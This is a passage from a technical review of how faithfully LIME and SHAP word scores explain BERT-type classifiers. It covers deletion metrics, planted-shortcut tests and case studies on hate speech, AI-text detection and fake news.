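A similar ambiguity still affects word scores, because two classifiers can have the same SHAP scores for a sentence but respond differently when a word is deleted. For example, an additive classifier that gives "not" −2.5, "good" +0.5 and "film" 0 has the same prediction and SHAP scores for "not good film" as the original classifier. Deleting "good" lowers the additive classifier's log odds by 0.5 but raises the original's by 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for very simple functions with a single group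 of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing an exact question and then testing the model directly. For example, deleting "good" and running BERT again shows how the output changes without that word. The result depends on how the word is removed, but it requires no assumption about how to divide credit among words.

### Reducing the variation and measuring it

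When *S-LIME* (2021) ran ordinary LIME 100 times on one medical record and kept the top five inputs each time, only three inputs appeared consistently. The simplest remedy is to use more samples, which on Yelp raised the time per explanation from 3.5 seconds to about two minutes. *S-LIME* chooses the number automatically by adding samples until a statistical test indicates that the choice of inputs is stable, so the user can't know in advance how many model calls it will require.

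Averaging over seeds takes about as much compute as one long run with the same total number of samples, and is about as accurate if each run has many more samples than words. It also gives error bars, which can be calculated from the spread between runs. Suppose five runs give "slow" scores of 2.4, 2.7, 2.6, 2.9 and 2.4, and "scrolling" scores of 0.9, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7. The means with 95% intervals are 2.6 ± 0.3 and 0.4 ± 0.6. "Slow" clearly supports the complaint, but the interval for "scrolling" includes zero, so the sign of its score is uncertain. Fixing the seed makes the scores repeatable but hides this uncertainty. DIANNA leaves the seed unset by default.

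#### Training a model to predict the scores

Yang and colleagues trained a second BERT to predict Shapley values directly from the text. The training data were scores they had computed with 25 random orders per text. The trained model needs less than 50 milliseconds per explanation and always returns the same scores for the same text. On Yelp, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the reference scores, compared with 0.51 for Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples. On MNLI, it did worse than Kernel SHAP, at 0.42 compared with 0.60.

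Most of the computing time comes before the first explanation. The researchers found that about 5,000 Yelp texts were enough for training, but computing the reference scores at 184 seconds per text takes about 255 hours on one graphics processor. The estimator saves time overall compared with 2,000-sample Kernel SHAP only after roughly 27,500 explanations, and a new classifier generally needs a new estimator. Training also introduces randomness. Scores from estimators trained on the same data with different seeds had correlations of about 0.77 with each other.

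#### What to report

Differences in settings and definitions don't shrink with more computing, so readers need to know what the researchers chose. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, shown here with examples for BERT:

| What to report | Example for word scores |
|---|---|
| Model and output | BERT-base, log odds of complaint |
| Units and display | Whole words, signed scores, top ten shown |
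| Reference input | Every hidden token becomes [MASK] |
| Meaning of absence | One fixed replacement, not an average |
| Sampling design | All orders, or only those a tree permits |
| Mathematical properties | Whether scores add up to the output |
| Samples, seeds and error | 8,000 samples, five seeds, 95% intervals |
| Sanity check | Whether scores change after randomising BERT's weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | One test of each |
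| Known weaknesses | Unfamiliar masked text, interactions between words |

Most items take one sentence to report. The sanity check and the two tests require further experiments, but they are also the most useful for judging whether to trust the scores.

### Stable scores can still be unfaithful

Repeating an explanation reveals its random error but not its systematic error. For a score that should have the value φ, the average squared error of an estimate is

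error = (average estimate − φ)² + variance between runs

More samples shrink only the second term. With enough samples, every LIME run gives "film" the same false score. The SHAP library's Partition explainer doesn't sample, but when it splits a phrase's score equally among the words, the resulting scores can still misrepresent them.

The trained estimator shows the same problem on real classifiers. Yang and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens and measured how far BERT's accuracy fell. Accuracy fell further with the estimator's rankings than with Kernel SHAP's at 200 samples, but less than with Kernel SHAP's at 2,000. On Yelp, Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples was therefore more faithful than the estimator, even though its rankings had a correlation of only 0.37 between runs.

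Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their scores are right, and *Order in the Court* rejects rank correlation between methods as a measure of quality. If LIME and SHAP both hide words with [MASK], and every [MASK] pushes BERT towards "complaint", both will wrongly give neutral words negative scores for that label.

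## How faithful are LIME and SHAP scores when tested on BERT?

The most common tests of faithfulness remove high-scoring words and measure how far the classifier's output falls. LIME and SHAP usually beat gradient and attention methods in these tests, but the tests alter the text much as LIME and SHAP do. Other researchers plant words in the training data so that they know which words BERT relies on. In their tests, LIME almost always finds a word that decides the label alone, but it often misses one of the words when two decide the label together.

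### Deletion tests

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after one removes the highest-scoring words. Sufficiency is the fall after one keeps only those words and removes the rest:

comprehensiveness = p(text) − p(text without the top words)

sufficiency = p(text) − p(top words alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. ERASER, a 2020 benchmark, made both measures standard, and researchers still use them, for example in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026).

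The classifier that had learned to rely on exclamation marks gave "The scrolling is slow!" log odds of 3.0 for a complaint. The log odds were 2.7 without "slow" and 0.3 without the exclamation mark. Suppose they are 0 with both removed, and that the other words have no effect. One explanation ranks "slow" first and the exclamation mark second, and another reverses them. The table shows the probability of a complaint when words are removed in each order, and when only the top-ranked words are kept.

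| Number of words | Removed, "slow" first | Removed, "!" first | Kept, "slow" first | Kept, "!" first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.937 | 0.574 | 0.574 | 0.937 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.953 |

When only the top-ranked word is tested, the explanation that puts "slow" first has a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.38. The other explanation has a comprehensiveness of 0.38 and a sufficiency of 0.02. The test correctly ranks this second explanation higher, even though it looks absurd to a reader.

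A deletion curve plots the probability against the number of words removed. The average fall over all six points, from no words removed to all five, is the area between this curve and the original prediction. It is 0.30 when "slow" is removed first and 0.36 when the exclamation mark is removed first. The gap between the two orders is much smaller than after removing one word, because both have removed the two important words by the second step. The equivalent averages for sufficiency are 0.14 and 0.08.

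Values from either test are hard to interpret on their own. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes sufficiency as useful for ranking methods but vague in absolute terms, and finds that it reflects the effect of the words outside the explanation. For instance, if the customer added some praise to the review, p(text) would fall while p(top words alone) stayed the same, so sufficiency would improve even though the explanation had not.

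### Why the tests favour LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP calculate their scores from the same kind of altered text that deletion tests use to evaluate them, while gradient methods do not. LIME chooses how many words to remove at random, with every number equally likely. The Shapley formula gives the same total weight to every number of words already present, and the area under a deletion curve also weights every number of removed words equally. The match can be even closer if the method and the test use the same replacement for a missing word, as in the experiments by Pham and colleagues, where each method scored best on the test that used its own removal rule.

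Zhou and Shah (2022) prove in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that leave-one-out scores are optimal on two common metrics. One checks whether deleting the top word changes the predicted label, and the other checks whether the scores rank the words by the effect of deleting each one alone. Leave-one-out scores are optimal on both because they are defined by that effect.

No simple formula gives the best ranking for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but a program can search for it. A sentence of 19 words, the average length in Zhou and Shah's data, has about 10^17 possible rankings. Their search starts by trying each word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, tries each remaining word in the next place, and continues until it has ranked every word. They tested it on a RoBERTa classifier for film-review sentences, averaging over the whole curve:

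| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient length | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |

If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, Zhou and Shah recommend searching for the explanation that scores best on them instead of using LIME. The search also did well in tests with known answers, and they found no strong evidence that it exploited oddities of the classifier. Hase and colleagues likewise search for the words that optimise each measure.

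The same result may also be a reason for caution, because a ranking can score highest just by being fitted to the test. For someone who wants to know which words change BERT's output when removed, a deletion test is direct evidence, and a method designed for that test makes sense. The result is much weaker evidence that LIME is more faithful than gradients in general, because gradients don't measure the effect of removing a word.

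### Do the metrics agree?

An explanation can rank best on one faithfulness metric and worst on another. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four explanations of how an older type of network labeled the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation was the best by the share of words one has to remove to change the label, but the worst by sufficiency. The leave-one-out explanation was the worst by the first metric and the best by sufficiency.

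To compare six metrics, they measured how often each preferred a real explanation to random scores, which they call diagnosticity. They used 8,000 pairs of explanations for each of three datasets. The real explanations came from LIME, leave-one-out and four gradient methods. The results for BERT, averaged over the datasets, were:

| Metric | Preferred the real explanation | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|
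| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with the output as words are added | 73.3% | 87 |
| Share of words to remove before the label changes | 67.6% | 39 |
| Correlation of scores with the effect of deleting each word | 66.9% | 87 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 1 |

The last metric does so badly because removing one word rarely changes the label, so the metric usually can't distinguish the two explanations. The share of words needed to change the label can also fail as a metric, because the label may never change if BERT gives an empty text the same label as the full one, however good the ranking is.

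Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which need few model calls and have high diagnosticity, meaning that they usually rate a real explanation above random scores. That is a low standard, though, and on BERT even comprehensiveness fails to meet it for almost a quarter of the pairs. Some of these failures may come from the explanations rather than the metric, because the study assumes that every method beats random scores. The test is also still circular for LIME and leave-one-out, which remove words just as the metrics do. These metrics are therefore better suited to comparing averages over many texts than to judging a single explanation.

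#### Removing part of a word

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, object that the usual tests treat all the top words alike. Two explanations that pick the same top words get the same result, even if one gives nearly all the credit to a single word. Zhao and Aletras instead set a share of the coordinates in each word's vector to zero, in proportion to the word's score. In a soft version of comprehensiveness, a word with a score of 0.8 loses about 614 of BERT's 768 coordinates, and a word with a score of 0.1 loses about 77.

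The soft version of comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 0.529, compared with 0.394 for the ordinary one. For sufficiency, the values were 0.462 and 0.349. These are much lower than those Chan and colleagues found. One reason may be that Zhao and Aletras count any rise in probability as no change. If removing the top words raises the probability for both explanations, they tie, and the real one does not score as more faithful. The studies also used different datasets and methods, and the later one did not include LIME or SHAP. A metric's diagnosticity therefore depends heavily on how researchers set up the comparison.

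### Planted shortcuts

One can avoid the circularity by giving BERT a shortcut and checking whether an explanation method finds it. Sarpong and Commey value this approach because it provides a known answer about what the model relies on, which words marked by people can't do. Bastings and colleagues developed a full protocol:

1. Add new tokens, such as #0 and #1, to the model's vocabulary. They don't occur in the original data, so they have no other meaning.
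2. Pick a text at random from the training data, insert a token at a random position, and set the label to match the token. "A dull film" might become "A dull #1 film" with the label "positive".
3. Repeat this until the training set is 20% larger, and fine-tune BERT on the mixture. Fine-tune a second BERT on the original data only.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Explain the first model's predictions and check whether the planted tokens have the highest scores.

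The fourth step checks that BERT relies on the planted tokens. The new labels don't depend on the rest of the text, so a model that ignores the tokens can do no better than chance. The models trained on the original data got 50% of these texts right, while those trained on the mixture got between 99.7% and 100%. On ordinary test texts, training on the mixture lowered BERT's accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 points on average. The model trained on the mixture is therefore a normal BERT classifier that also uses a known shortcut.

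Bastings and colleagues used three types of shortcut:

- **Single token:** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

The last two resemble shortcuts that BERT learns from real data. In film reviews, for example, it can learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where no single word is enough and the order matters. To keep BERT from relying on one token alone, the researchers also inserted single tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels.

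#### What LIME found

Precision is the share of planted tokens ranked first, for a single-token shortcut, or in the first two places, for the other shortcuts. Besides SST-2, the datasets were IMDB, whose film reviews are about ten times longer, and a set of toxic and non-toxic Wikipedia comments. LIME replaced removed words with the unknown-word token, except in the column marked [MASK].

| Dataset | Shortcut | LIME, 3,000 copies | LIME, 100 copies | LIME, 3,000 copies, [MASK] | Gradient length |
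|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Single token | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SST-2 | Token in context | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| SST-2 | Ordered pair | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| IMDB | Single token | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| IMDB | Token in context | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| IMDB | Ordered pair | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Toxicity | Single token | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
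| Toxicity | Token in context | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity | Ordered pair | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

LIME finds a single decisive token in at least 98% of texts when it uses 3,000 copies, but with 100 copies it misses a third of such tokens in the toxicity data.

When there are two tokens to find, a method that always finds just one has a precision of 0.50, so LIME's 0.59 on toxicity means that it usually finds only one. The other can be far down the list. To find both tokens of this type, a reader would have to go through an average of 77 tokens in the toxicity data and 97 in the IMDB reviews, compared with two when using gradient length.

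Replacing the unknown-word token with [MASK] makes little difference in most rows but lowers precision from 0.88 to 0.62 for tokens in context on SST-2. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token works better because fine-tuning randomly replaces some words with it. This fits the evidence that BERT handles gaps better after training on texts that contain them. All the results come from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

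#### Why LIME misses half of a pair

Sampling error is probably not the cause, because precision hardly rises beyond 1,000 copies. The cause also doesn't seem to be that the rest of the text supports the same label and makes the planted tokens redundant, because the results were very similar on test texts in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label.

The additive form of the explanation may be responsible. Suppose the rule is that #0 followed by #1 means label 0, and that BERT has learned a rough version of it. The log odds of label 0 are +3 if only #0 is present, −3 if only #1 is present, +6 if both are present in this order, and 0 if neither is. The Shapley value of #1 is then

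½ × (−3 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 3) = 0

and that of #0 is 6. In a long text, LIME with a wide kernel gives roughly the same scores. Yet BERT does use #1, because deleting it halves the log odds. As with "good" in "not good film", the token has opposite effects depending on what else is present, and here they cancel.

The numbers are invented, and nobody checked whether BERT behaved this way when only one token was present. But the example shows that a method can compute its scores correctly and still miss half of a shortcut. It also suggests that SHAP, which Bastings and colleagues did not test, would have the same problem.

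#### Gradient length wins one test and loses the other

Gradient length is the best method for finding planted tokens in BERT, with a precision of at least 0.87 throughout, but it has the worst comprehensiveness of any real method in Zhou and Shah's table. This is probably partly because a length is never negative, so a ranking by gradient length mixes words that support the prediction with words that oppose it. Deleting an opposing word raises the prediction's probability, so the mixing lowers the method's score in a deletion test, but it does no harm when the only task is to find influential tokens.

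Bastings and colleagues recommend that developers who suspect a shortcut use gradient length rather than more complex methods. But gradient length doesn't show which class a word supports, and how well it works depends on the model. On an LSTM, its precision for two-token shortcuts was only about 0.5.

The planted tokens are also easier to find than natural cues. Each one has a single meaning and, alone or with its partner, completely determines the label. An actor's name in a film review predicts the sentiment only some of the time, and BERT may combine it with many other cues. LIME's precision on real shortcuts is therefore likely to be lower than in the table. Word scores can't highlight some shortcuts at all, such as a tendency to predict that one sentence follows from another when they share many words.

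### Faithful and plausible at once

LIME and SHAP also did well in Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, which tested whether explanations have to sacrifice one for the other. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on film-review sentences, requests to a voice assistant, and newsgroup posts. To measure plausibility, they had GPT-4 rank the words by importance, after checking on smaller samples that its rankings resembled those of a language researcher. They then ran deletion tests on GPT-4's rankings too. The results for BERT on the newsgroup posts were:

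| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.887 | −0.057 |
| LIME | 0.688 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4 | 0.585 | 0.307 |
| Attention weights | 0.435 | 0.419 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.216 | 0.613 |

The negative sufficiency means that BERT's confidence was slightly higher with only the top words than with the full text. GPT-4 was given the label but had no access to BERT, and it still beat the attention and gradient methods. This suggests that BERT mostly relied on words that a reader would expect, which makes it easy for an explanation to be both faithful and plausible. That would be harder for a classifier that relies on punctuation.

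On the two datasets with shorter texts, Shapley values and LIME shared over 60% of their top four words with GPT-4. Lu and Ma call this overlap significant, but the texts averaged only seven to nine words. Two random choices of four words from a seven-word text share 57% of them on average, so the overlap is barely better than chance. The correlation between the full rankings was also weak. The study shows that faithfulness and plausibility don't have to conflict, but it is poor evidence that they usually occur together. Sarpong and Commey report that even methods that do well on tests of the model often fail to find the words that people mark as evidence in ERASER.

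Some studies use the two terms interchangeably. Mihaila and colleagues, for instance, describe LIME-LLM's better agreement with human-marked words as an improvement in "local explanation fidelity". They also tested only correctly classified texts, where BERT is more likely to have used the words that people would choose, so their results give little evidence about whether the scores would reveal the cause of an error.

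### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests on BERT still favour SHAP, though not on every measure. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) compared SHAP with a dozen attention-based methods, but not with LIME. They used BERT classifiers for film reviews and news topics, and removed tokens by replacing them with a mask token. They measured comprehensiveness, sufficiency and how well the top 20% of tokens alone reproduced BERT's original labels, using the F1 score.

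The strongest competing method multiplies the attention from [CLS] to each token by the gradient, ignores negative gradients, and averages the result over all layers and heads. The table compares this method with SHAP, attention weights alone, and random scores.

| Dataset | Measure | SHAP | Attention × gradient | Attention alone | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | F1 | 0.873 | 0.845 | 0.735 | 0.630 |
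| SST-2 | Comprehensiveness | 0.219 | 0.227 | 0.134 | 0.070 |
| SST-2 | Sufficiency | 0.149 | 0.153 | 0.221 | 0.279 |
| IMDb | F1 | 0.859 | 0.812 | 0.752 | 0.570 |
| IMDb | Comprehensiveness | 0.178 | 0.236 | 0.133 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | Sufficiency | 0.179 | 0.208 | 0.237 | 0.302 |
| AG News | F1 | 0.936 | 0.928 | 0.897 | 0.746 |
| AG News | Comprehensiveness | 0.163 | 0.144 | 0.087 | 0.020 |
| AG News | Sufficiency | 0.160 | 0.170 | 0.208 | 0.296 |

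SHAP ranks first in seven of the nine rows. The difference in comprehensiveness is within the margin of error on SST-2 but not on IMDb. IMDb reviews are long, so SHAP may not have had enough model calls to separate the important words from their neighbours. On sentences of up to 15 tokens, where Eggen and colleagues could compute exact Shapley values, SHAP did equally well, with a comprehensiveness of 0.216 against 0.215. The competing method also takes much less computation, since it needs only one forward and one backward pass through BERT.

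SHAP's comprehensiveness on SST-2 is 0.219 in Eggen and colleagues' study but 0.612 in Zhou and Shah's. The two studies use different models and different formulas. Eggen and colleagues add up the drops in predicted probability after removing 0%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, then divide by five. Removing 0% changes nothing, so the score could not exceed 0.6 even if the probability fell from 1 to 0 at each of the other three points. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if they used the same model, formula and removal rule.

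#### Film reviews and hate speech

Firmawan and Darnoto (2026), in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, tested SHAP on film reviews and on tweets, some of which contained hate speech. Besides BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, they used DeBERTa-v3, a newer encoder that represents a word's content and its position separately. They replaced the top tokens with [MASK] and measured the average change in confidence on 200 texts from each dataset. With five tokens masked, the changes in percentage points were:

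| Model | Film reviews, SHAP | Film reviews, attention | Tweets, SHAP | Tweets, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.7 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | 47.1 | 31.7 | 37.4 | 23.5 |
| DistilBERT | 38.5 | 26.1 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 49.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 25.1 |

SHAP beats attention in every comparison, including those with one or three tokens masked. This is expected in a deletion test, and attention from the last layer is a weak baseline. The study also has no random baseline, which matters most for the tweets, where five tokens are about a quarter of the text.

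Firmawan and Darnoto attribute the smaller changes on tweets to slang and implied meaning, which spread the evidence over more words. Class imbalance could also explain them. Only 5.8% of the tweets are hate speech, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 12, and the other tweets may have no hateful word to remove. The four models were also less accurate (85.1% to 91.3%) than a classifier that always answers "not hate speech" would be (94.2%). The results on film reviews are therefore more informative.

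The table also isn't enough to support the study's conclusion that SHAP explains DeBERTa-v3 more faithfully than BERT. The change in confidence depends on how the model reacts to missing words as well as on the explanation. Zhao and Aletras partly correct for this by dividing each fall in confidence by the fall for a blank input.

#### ModernBERT

LIME and SHAP can favour certain positions in a text, and a newer encoder doesn't always reduce this. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on sequences of 20 random tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so an unbiased method should put its top score on each position equally often. They measured the departure from this with a distance that is 0 for no bias and 1 at most, averaged over ten training runs. The ranges cover three artificial datasets:

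| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.15–0.24 | 0.03–0.12 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.19–0.26 | 0.10–0.26 |
| Plain gradients | 0.39–0.53 | 0.05–0.66 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal the strong bias of plain gradients. On the dataset where Kamp and colleagues report them, both were close to zero for every method. They see this as a weakness of the metrics, but zero is a reasonable result for a model that has learned nothing, because removing any word makes almost no difference to its output. The top word then has only the largest of many tiny scores. A deletion test can't show which ranking is better in that situation, and an explanation that displays only the ranking would hide that no word matters.

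The researchers also trained both models to recognise statements about cause and effect, which they did almost perfectly. Each test text had three sentences, and the test set included them in all six orders. If a method's scores depend on the words and not their positions, its top word should fall in the first, second and third sentence equally often. For ModernBERT's causal texts, the distance from this pattern was 0.01 with LIME and 0.11 with Partition SHAP, the highest of the six methods. Since both methods explained the same models, the difference must come largely from the methods. One possible cause is the Partition explainer's limit on model calls. These texts averaged 64 words, so SHAP may have scored whole phrases, and reordering the sentences changes how it divides the text.

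In this task, LIME's top words for BERT were mostly causal verbs such as "produce" and "increases", which is plausible. But the experiment tests only whether the explanations depend on sentence order. It doesn't test whether the model used the verbs they highlight, because there is no planted answer to check them against.

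## What have word scores shown about BERT classifiers?

The newsgroup classifier in the original LIME paper is still one of the clearest cases of word scores exposing a fault, although it was a support vector machine, an older type of model than BERT. It was 94% accurate, but the word scores showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues then tested it on 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity, and it got only 57.3% of them right, little better than guessing. After they removed many of these words from the training data and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on newsgroup posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

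People with no training in machine learning could make this kind of repair too. Each online worker looked at ten posts with explanations and marked words to delete. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in all, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which none of the workers had seen. Removing the headers didn't fully solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

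In this case, LIME suggested the fault, and new data and retraining confirmed it. Many studies of BERT-type classifiers stop at the scores.

### Findings about BERT-type classifiers

#### News bias

Ghosh used SHAP to compare two transformer classifiers that label sentences from news articles as biased or unbiased. One is a RoBERTa model with extra pre-training for this subject. On the same test sentences, the RoBERTa model labeled 12 unbiased sentences as biased, and the other classifier mislabeled 37.

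Ghosh reports false-positive rates of 5.7% and 15.6%, but these are the shares of false positives among the sentences chosen for SHAP (12 of 212 and 37 of 237). The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the classifiers flagged about 3% and 8% of all unbiased sentences as biased. The RoBERTa model is still clearly better on this measure, though it also misses more biased sentences.

Ghosh explains these errors using word scores alone, without editing any sentences or retraining either model. In the classifier with more false positives, the average word score was larger in sentences it wrongly flagged than in those it rightly flagged, and Ghosh concludes that this classifier relies on strong but misleading cues. Sentence length could produce the same pattern. SHAP scores add up to the change in probability, so a change of 0.6 gives an average of 0.06 per word in a ten-word sentence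 and 0.02 in a thirty-word one. Some of the top words in the false positives, such as "said" and "Tuesday", had negative scores, which means they lowered the probability of the wrong prediction and can't have caused it.

#### Text written by AI

In a similar study, *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (November 2026), Morloher, Reschke and Mady tested DistilBERT and RoBERTa detectors of AI-written text on 1,199 human news articles and 3,597 that language models had written from the same headlines. The RoBERTa model they studied most closely flagged only one human article but missed 52% of the AI-written ones.

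Morloher and colleagues averaged SHAP scores over 50 AI-written articles that the model had correctly identified. "If", "interested" and "questions" were among the words that contributed most to the "AI" label. The researchers trace these words to closing lines that invite readers to get in touch, which they consider a habit of language models trained to be helpful. But their prompt asked for articles for a neighbourhood app, where such invitations would be normal, so the invitations may come from the prompt. In an AI-written article that the classifiers mislabelled as human, invented names such as "Mesa County Courthouse" contributed to the "human" label.

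The same RoBERTa model misclassified 17% of human-written Wikipedia introductions as AI-written. Morloher and colleagues suggest that it misclassifies formal writing as AI text, citing an entry in which "John", "original" and "an" each push the prediction towards "AI" with a score of exactly 0.0149. They used SHAP's Partition explainer, so these tokens probably received equal shares of one phrase's score, and "an" may have had no effect of its own.

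One could easily test each of these ideas by deleting the closing invitation, or replacing "Mesa County Courthouse" with "the courthouse", and running the classifier again. The error rates are real, but Morloher and colleagues report no such edits, so these ideas are still hypotheses.

#### Identity terms in hate speech

The evidence that BERT can rely too heavily on the names of social groups is much stronger. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, of which 2,027 contained hate speech. They scored words with Sampling and Occlusion, a method related to LIME and SHAP. It hides a word or phrase and averages the change in output over versions of the text in which a language model has replaced the neighbouring words. "Muslim", "mexican" and other identity terms were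 among the 20 words with the highest average scores across the test posts.

Kennedy and colleagues then ran the classifier on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained such terms and, apart from quotations, presumably no hate speech. It flagged 22% of them. They tried two remedies. One was to delete 25 identity terms from the training and test texts. The other was to penalise high scores for these terms during training, by adding this to the quantity that training minimises:

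α · Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers the identity terms in the text, φ(w) is a term's score, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

| BERT trained on Gab posts | F1 on Gab test posts | News articles correctly left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 90.1% |

Deleting the identity terms more than halved the false alarms, which confirms that the classifier relied on them. It also made the classifier worse at finding hate speech, because the same words help identify whom a hateful post attacks. The strong penalty reduced false alarms as much, with a smaller loss in hate speech detection. The identity terms' lower scores after penalised training are weak evidence that the penalty worked, since the training lowered them directly, but the news articles are an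 independent test.

The fault also depended on the training data. When Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, it left 92.3% of a similar set of news articles unflagged, and deleting the identity terms hardly changed that percentage.

Sentiment classifiers can have a comparable fault. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier studies in which BERT models trained on IMDb film reviews largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". Changing only the rating tests this directly.

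#### Fake news

Removing a suspicious word may not solve the problem in ISOT, a popular collection of real and fake news, because all its real articles come from the news agency Reuters. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles but only 0.04% of the fake ones. In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) applied LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients to this collection, but their classifiers were an LSTM and a convolutional network, not BERT. They didn't test any particular word. One of the articles they display still contains "reuters", so their classifiers could have learned from the name.

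Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, retrained a linear classifier after deleting the agency's name from every article. Its F1 score fell only from 0.994 to 0.989. When duplicate articles were also removed, deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights still left an F1 of 0.926. The remaining evidence was the difference in general style between news agency writing and web publishing.

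DistilBERT learned these differences even better. It reached an F1 of 0.999 on articles from the same mix of topics with the agency's name removed. When Verma trained it on some topics and tested it on others, F1 fell to 0.26 because it labelled almost everything as fake. Part of the fall came from the smaller share of fake articles in the new test, but after correcting for that, F1 was still only 0.69, against 0.94 for the best linear classifier. Verma did not use LIME or SHAP. If either method had highlighted "Reuters" in a classifier trained on the original articles, the scores might have described that classifier correctly, but removing the name would not have produced one that could recognise false news.

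### Checking a suspicious score

Suppose a BERT classifier trained on the original ISOT articles gives a story log odds of 4.0 for "real". The story begins "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -", and SHAP gives "Reuters" a score of 1.5, one of the highest in the text. A developer suspects a shortcut and deletes "(Reuters)", which leaves a perfectly normal opening. With invented numbers, these are some of the possible results:

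| Edit | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "(Reuters)" | Log odds fall to 2.5 | The classifier relies on the name in this story |
| Delete "(Reuters)" | Log odds stay at 3.9 | It doesn't need the name, but may have another cue |
| Delete some other name | Log odds fall by as much as for "Reuters" | It reacts to missing names in general |
| Add "(Reuters)" to fake stories | Most become "real" | The name can decide the label by itself |

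A result of 3.9 doesn't prove that the SHAP score was wrong. The developer could next delete "WASHINGTON", which also marks the story as agency news. If this alone leaves log odds of 3.8 but deleting both leaves only 0.9, either cue is nearly enough without the other. The Shapley value of "Reuters", with the rest of the text held fixed, is then

½ × (3.8 − 0.9) + ½ × (4.0 − 3.9) = 1.5

The score is correct here, but anyone who took it to mean that deleting the name would lower the log odds by 1.5 would have been wrong. If deleting both had also left the log odds near 4, the developer would have good reason to distrust the score.

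A single story could be unusual, so the developer should repeat the edits on a few hundred stories. Retraining without the name wouldn't show whether the first classifier had used it. Verma's results suggest that accuracy would hardly change, but this would only show that the collection contains other cues.

### From single texts to the whole classifier

LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time, but developers usually want to know what a classifier does in general. The simplest way to combine explanations is to average each word's scores over all the texts that contain it. Researchers can average either the signed scores or their absolute values, and the results can differ widely. If "good" scores +2 in half of the reviews that contain it and −2 in the other half, where "not" precedes it, the signed average is 0 and the average absolute value is 2. The signed average makes the word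 look irrelevant, while the average absolute value shows that it matters but not that its effect depends on context.

In Ghosh's study, the word "illegal" had an average score of 0.35 in sentences that the classifier with more false positives flagged correctly and 0.14 in sentences it flagged wrongly. A single average over both groups would fall between these values and describe neither group. Separate averages still can't show what in the surrounding text made the difference. The classifier wrongly flagged only 37 sentences, so the lower average may come from very few examples.

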